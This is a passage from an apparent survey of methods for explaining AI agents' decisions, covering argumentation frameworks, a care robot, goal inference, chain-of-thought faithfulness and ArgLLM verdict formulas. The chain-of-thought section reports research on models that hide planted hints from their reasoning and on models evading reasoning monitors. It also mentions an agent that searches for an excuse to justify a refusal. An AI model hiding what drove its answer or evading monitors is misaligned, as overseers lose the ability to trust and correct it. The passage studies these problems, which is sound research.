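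An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce the crash and a necessary set to prevent it. Borg and Bex's sufficient and necessary arguments differ in a similar way, but their method needs access to the arguments, while Yaacov and colleagues' method needs only a simulator in which to run the car. The simulator-based method can therefore identify the obstacles that caused the crash, but not how the network processed them.

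Researchers also use removal to check whether other explanations are faithful. Some neural networks give each object in a scene an attention weight. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges the use of a high weight as a sign that the object influenced the decision. It removes each object in turn from simulated traffic and measures how the car's driving changes. These measurements are a better guide to causes than the weights, although removing objects one at a time can miss two objects if the driving changes only when both are removed.

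*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) applies a similar test to driving models that process images and language. When researchers masked an object, people changed their decisions only if the object mattered, but the models changed theirs about equally often either way. Such a model could produce a convincing counterfactual about a pedestrian who had little effect on its decision.

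### Combining the methods

These methods are easier to combine than the table might suggest, because a contrastive answer can itself be an argument. The answer "Both routes meet the deadline, and only the corridor saves battery, so the corridor is better" has premises and a conclusion, and a supervisor can attack the premise that the corridor meets the deadline. The reply would then have to mention the roster and the unchecked door, which the contrastive answer left out.

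An argumentation framework can also generate counterfactuals. For example, removing the argument that the cleaners are off yields "If I had not known that the cleaners were off, I would have taken the lift." Model reconciliation can then help choose which arguments to mention. A supervisor who already knows about the deadline, the battery and the cleaners' habits needs to be told only the argument from the roster.

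The threshold from expected utility can be added as another premise. A robot that combined these methods might explain: "I took the corridor rather than the lift because it saves battery. I had not checked whether the door was unlocked, but the cleaners are off tonight, so I put the chance at 95 per cent. If the chance had been below 83 per cent, I would have taken the lift."

This explanation is better than any of the six above, but only if the robot used the threshold. If it decided by argument alone, it would also have taken the corridor on the nights when the guard brought the chance down to 80 per cent, and the last sentence would be false.

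## Agents whose decisions are learned

A designer who wrote the hospital robot's rules can check them for an 83 per cent threshold. If the robot learned to decide from examples, there may be no written rule to check. An argument for its choice then has to be based on what it learned, how it behaves, or the reasons it gives.

### A care robot with a learned principle

The first of these sources works for a robot that looks after an elderly patient, described by Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for another task. It chooses in three steps:

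1. It reduces its sensor data and other input to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "the patient refused the medicine".
2. A decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, rates how far each action would satisfy or violate seven duties. The ratings run from 2 (satisfies the duty well) to −2 (violates it badly).
3. A learned principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them. The robot takes the action at the top.

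A program learns the principle from pairs of actions where ethicists agreed which was better. The principle has ten clauses, each listing a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The program starts with minimums so low that every pair passes, then raises them until no pair in the wrong order passes and every pair in the right order still does.

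In the main example, it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, so the robot builds no argument for them. The other four actions differ on four duties:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
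| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning is preferred to charging because it meets the seventh clause, which requires the preferred action to be at least one degree better at minimising harm and at most two degrees worse at doing good. Warning is two degrees better than charging at minimising harm and equal to it at doing good. It also meets the clause's conditions on the duties not shown. Charging meets none of the ten clauses when compared with warning.

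Liao and colleagues translate this into ABA. The assumption behind each action is that its ethical effects are acceptable, and one rule derives "warn" from "the effects of warning are acceptable". Under another rule, if the seventh clause holds and the effects of warning are acceptable, the effects of charging are not, which gives an argument against charging. Nothing attacks the assumption behind warning, so the robot accepts "warn" and rejects "charge". It could explain, "I warned the patient instead of charging because a warning does more to prevent harm. That outweighs keeping my battery ready, even if the patient loses some autonomy."

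Liao and colleagues prove that an action holds credulously exactly when it can come first in the robot's ordering, and that a unique best action holds sceptically. The arguments therefore always support the action the robot would choose. The explanation is still post hoc, because the robot made its decision by sorting the actions rather than by using the arguments.

The explanation also makes the principle look more moderate than it is. It mentions one degree of lost autonomy, so a relative of the patient might think that a greater loss would have changed the decision. But the seventh clause puts no limit on the loss of autonomy. Notifying the overseer reduces autonomy twice as much as warning does, yet it still ranks above charging under the same clause.

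If the relative asked why harm outweighs autonomy, the answer would be in the cases the ethicists judged, but Liao and colleagues had not yet linked the clauses to those cases. They also did not test the explanations on anyone. They chose to give justifications partly because an earlier study had found them the most effective type of explanation for changing users' attitudes to a system, which is a measure only of persuasion.

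### Perceptions that may be wrong

In that example, the robot treats all its perceptions as facts. In a second one, it perceives that its battery is low and also that it is fully charged. Liao and colleagues therefore make "low", "fully charged" and "the battery is normal" assumptions, and add three rules:

- If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
- If the battery is fully charged and normal, it is not low.
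- The battery is abnormal.

The third rule is a fact, so it defeats the assumption that the battery is normal. Without that assumption, the robot can't use the second rule against "low", but the first still defeats "fully charged". The robot concludes that its battery is low, and can explain that it ignored the other reading because of the fault.

Without the fault report, "low" and "fully charged" would defeat each other, and each would hold credulously. The method would then give the robot no settled description of its situation, because it requires the robot to accept or reject every assumption sceptically. Yet the robot does not need to settle this question. Liao and colleagues also give the ratings for a low battery, and warning still comes first. The robot could explain that it would warn the patient whatever the state of its battery. (The battery does affect the order further down.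 They write that the rules stay the same when the battery is low, but by their own clauses a new rule then favours charging over looking for a task.)

The patient's refusal matters more, and the robot treats it as a fact. If the robot misheard a patient who had agreed to take the medicine, it would threaten to notify an overseer, and its explanation would present the refusal as certain. As with the illegible roster, the designer would have to make the refusal an assumption, because people wrote the rules about perceptions by hand and the robot learned only its ratings and its principle.

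### Inferring goals from behaviour

The care robot's principle was easy to turn into rules because it already consisted of clauses, but a neural network has none. Čyras and colleagues describe two methods for explaining networks with arguments, both of which only approximate the network. One extracts rules from a group of networks and uses them as arguments. The other maps a network's inputs, intermediate components and outputs onto an argumentation framework.

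Another option is to ignore the agent's internal workings and observe what it does. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method of this kind for self-driving cars. Researchers divide recorded driving into states and count how often the car takes each action in each state and where the action leads. They also list goals the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's "intention" towards a goal is the probability that it will achieve that goal from its present state. If it brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the explanation might be that it had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping achieved this.

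This number depends on both what the agent tends to choose and what its environment makes possible. Suppose one hospital robot heads for the corridor on 90 per cent of nights, and the door is unlocked on 95 per cent of them. Its intention to save battery is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A second robot always heads for the corridor, but its door is unlocked on only 60 per cent of nights. Its intention is only 0.6, although it chooses the corridor more often than the first robot. Montese proposes comparing the intention with the highest value the agent could reach by always choosing the best action. The first robot achieves about 90 per cent of its maximum of 0.95, and the second achieves all of its maximum of 0.6.

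A more basic objection is that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Every trip through the unlocked door saves battery and takes only 4 minutes, so the method gives "save battery" and "arrive within 4 minutes" the same value, and more trips like these can't separate them. Researchers would need to observe the robot when the two goals conflict, for example when the lift takes 3 minutes but uses more battery. They would also miss any goal they had not listed, such as avoiding the people in the lift. Montese points out that existing methods assume an agent has a single goal, or select the most probable ones, although an agent may pursue several at once. Her own method for working out how an agent prioritises its goals is still in progress.

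An agent's behaviour also reveals little about which of its premises are hypothetical. For example, a robot that has assumed the door is unlocked and one that has confirmed this may both drive straight into the corridor.

### Reasons that a language model writes

An observer can ask a language model to give reasons for its decision. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A language model controlling the hospital robot could easily write the argument given earlier for the corridor.

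This argument may not be faithful even if its premises are true and its conclusion follows. Suppose the model's instructions mention in passing that the head nurse prefers the corridor. That remark could change the model's choice, but the model might still cite only the battery and the cleaners. Training a model to write convincing reasoning does not ensure that the reasoning includes everything that affected the answer.

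In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested for such omissions by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Twelve reasoning models with publicly available parameters answered each of 498 questions once without a hint and then with different hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The five types of written hint caused models to switch in about a third of the runs, 10,276 times in total.

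| Hint | Switches | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

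Across all five types, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and was only weakly related to model size.

The result also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. These figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for key phrases and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. It gave a rate of 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor hint. The two methods probably differ because models often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as their reason, and an explanation that includes the deciding fact in this way can still misrepresent its role.

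Young based the design on an earlier test by Chen and colleagues. He reports that they found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while he found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader, and the model may have changed since. Each model answered without a hint only once, so some switches may have happened by chance, in which case reasoning that left out the hint would have been faithful. The tests are good evidence that models often omit what changed their answer, but not of how often they do so in ordinary use.

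A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so people who see only the final answer learn even less. Young thinks the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but they may have kept their replies short because they had been told only to select an answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard test questions, and finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but not entirely so. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly when testers instructed them to. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in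 monitorability from earlier models.

### Letting a formula reach the verdict

If a model's account of its decision is unreliable, a designer can have something other than the model make the final decision. In an argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, the language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a formula computes the verdict. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) present a program in *ArgLLM-App* that does this for any yes-or-no decision, and maintain that it gives people faithful explanations of its decisions and lets people contest them.

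The language model can also write arguments for and against its own arguments, and it gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A formula then turns these scores into final strengths, using a form of gradual argumentation like the one in the frailty robot. In a common version, *b* is an argument's starting score, *A* is the product of (1 − strength) over all its attackers, and *S* is the same product over all its supporters. Either product is 1 if it has no arguments to include. The argument's final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*A* − *S*) if *A* is greater than *S*, and *b* − *b*(*S* − *A*) otherwise.

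Suppose the claim is that the hospital robot should take the corridor, with a neutral starting score of 0.5. The model writes three arguments:

- The corridor saves battery (0.7, supports the claim).
- Cleaners lock the door at night (0.8, attacks the claim).
- The cleaners are off tonight (0.9, attacks the argument about the cleaners).

The third argument reduces the strength of the second from 0.8 to 0.08. For the claim, *A* is then 0.92 and *S* is 0.3, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.3) = 0.81. This is above 0.5, so the robot takes the corridor. Without the third argument, the claim's strength would be 0.45 and the robot would take the lift.

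The explanation of the step from arguments to verdict is faithful by construction. The robot can truthfully explain that it took the corridor because the cleaners were off, and that it would have taken the lift if that argument had scored below 0.125. A supervisor who knows that the roster is out of date can lower the argument's score and see the verdict change.

None of this explains why the model gave the roster a score of 0.9, or why it wrote these three arguments and no others. The model may have had information about the security guard and left it out. The remark about the head nurse could also have raised the first argument's score without appearing in any of the arguments. The formula ensures that the arguments and scores support the verdict, but the model could still produce arguments and scores to fit a particular verdict.

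Researchers are trying to make the arguments and scores easier to challenge. *ART* (2026) describes a tournament in which every supporting argument competes with every attacking one. A reader may find it easier to question which of two arguments won than to question a score of 0.7. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) concerns general frameworks that a program adapts to individual cases, such as treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. People can contest the framework as well as a single verdict.

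### What the formula does to accuracy

Dejl and colleagues report that ArgLLMs are competitive with chain-of-thought reasoning at checking claims. A newer comparison on debates is less favourable. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions, such as whether a petitioner won at the Supreme Court or whether a speaker changed someone's mind.

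| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one level of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.6% |
| The language model answers directly | 74.4% |
| A separate decision model answers directly | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' method, neutral starting score for the claim | 74.8% |
| Han and colleagues' method, starting score from the decision model | 78.4% |

The ArgLLM was about nine points less accurate than the same language model answering directly. Han and colleagues had the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, and they scored each argument's validity separately from its bearing on the claim. With a neutral starting score, these changes raised accuracy to about that of a direct answer.

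The rest of the improvement came from the starting score. In the best version, a separate model that specialises in choosing between fixed options uses the debate to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Replacing the neutral 0.5 with this estimate makes the system more accurate but harder to explain, because the verdict now depends partly on a number that no argument explains.

One of their examples, a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, shows both effects. The claim was that the side in favour would gain more support from the audience. The decision model gave this claim only 0.385, but the arguments raised it to 0.526, so the system correctly predicted a win. Without the attacks from two rebuttals, which questioned whether the opponents' emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters, the final strength would have been 0.492. The system can therefore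 truthfully report that these rebuttals changed its prediction, but it can't explain why the decision model gave 0.385.

The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80 per cent confident, they corrected 25 errors but introduced 33, so a user might reasonably see them as a second opinion for close cases. The formula also improved accuracy. When Han and colleagues let a language model decide from the same arguments, scores and starting estimate, its accuracy was lower, at 75.1 per cent.

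Han and colleagues reverse the order when checking facts against web pages, running the formal step first and then letting the language model decide. In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline describes a burn, but the article below it attributes the hole to vomiting. The system gives the article text a higher credibility score, so the text defeats the headline, and the model correctly answers "no". On a set of questions with conflicting sources, the method raised accuracy from 78.2 to 80.3 per cent. But the language model still sees the defeated headline and can rely on it, so the list of accepted evidence is not a faithful explanation of the answer in the way that an ArgLLM's calculation is.

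### How well language models reason about arguments

A designer could also let the language model do the formal step of working out which arguments survive. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 1,440 problems in ASPIC+. The twelve types of task include finding which claims hold, diagnosing why a claim fails, and changing the rules or preferences so that a given claim succeeds. A program checks each answer and counts it as a success only if it meets all the requirements of the task.

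Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the best result for five of them, separately for the first five and last five of the 15 levels. Later levels generally have longer chains of reasoning and more arguments that interact.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
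| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

The models often got most of an answer right, but not all of it. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to work out the status of several claims, it averaged 89.7 per cent with partial credit but got every claim right in only 34.2 per cent of problems. One mistake can matter a great deal in an explanation. If the hospital robot's model wrongly concluded that the argument about the cleaners still stood, the robot would choose the lift. To explain why it rejected an option, an agent must also be able to diagnose why a claim fails. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash fully succeeded at this in only 57.5 per cent of cases.

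Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on new problems of the same kind. Its success rate on problems kept out of training rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. On tasks that required it to produce a given result, such as defeating an accepted claim, the rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent, but on tasks that required it to analyse the arguments, it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. The model became much better at building a case for a given conclusion than at working out which conclusions hold. Such an agent would be good at finding excuses, like the office agent that searched for an assumption to justify a refusal.

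The study did not include Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. Almost all its problems are written in symbols, so the models may do better or worse with arguments in ordinary language. High scores also wouldn't show that a model's explanations are faithful, since a model can evaluate arguments well and still make its decisions on other grounds.

### Agents that disclose what they have not checked

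A language-model agent could list its hypothetical premises before it acts. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) gives debating agents a fixed format for this. Each agent must record its thesis and claims separately from its definitions, evidence, assumptions, counterpositions and uncertainties. The agent gives each assumption a strength between 0 and 1, and a claim can't be stronger than the weakest item it depends on.

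If the hospital robot used this format and gave "the door is unlocked" a strength of 0.6, no claim that relied on it could exceed 0.6. The overall strength of a thesis is the average strength of its claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. With the single claim that the corridor saves battery, the thesis has a strength of at most 0.3. If the robot adds that the corridor is quick, the limit rises to 0.4, even though both claims depend on the same unchecked door. Listing an uncertainty does not by itself lower the overall strength. A reader should therefore look at the list of assumptions rather than the overall strength.

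*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that act step by step and output a set of uncertainty scores with each action. These scores can show when to ask the user for clarification, but a list of assumptions is more useful for this because a high score may not show which fact the user should supply.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for agents that cancel bookings or delete folders. The agent may act only if, for every claim behind the action (such as "only one reservation fits this name"), it has seen that the claim holds, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone.

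Whether agents met this standard depended heavily on what their search tools returned. When a search showed one reservation and the number of matches, most of 36 earlier agents acted on the reservation shown, but most stopped when the search listed both reservations. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and then stopped.

If the search omits the second reservation, the agent has no sign that it exists. Zhao and colleagues show that any agent will then act without asking as often when there are two reservations as when there is one. Disclosure can still help. If the agent reports, "I cancelled the only reservation I found under this name, and you can undo this until midnight," a user who made two bookings can check which one it cancelled.
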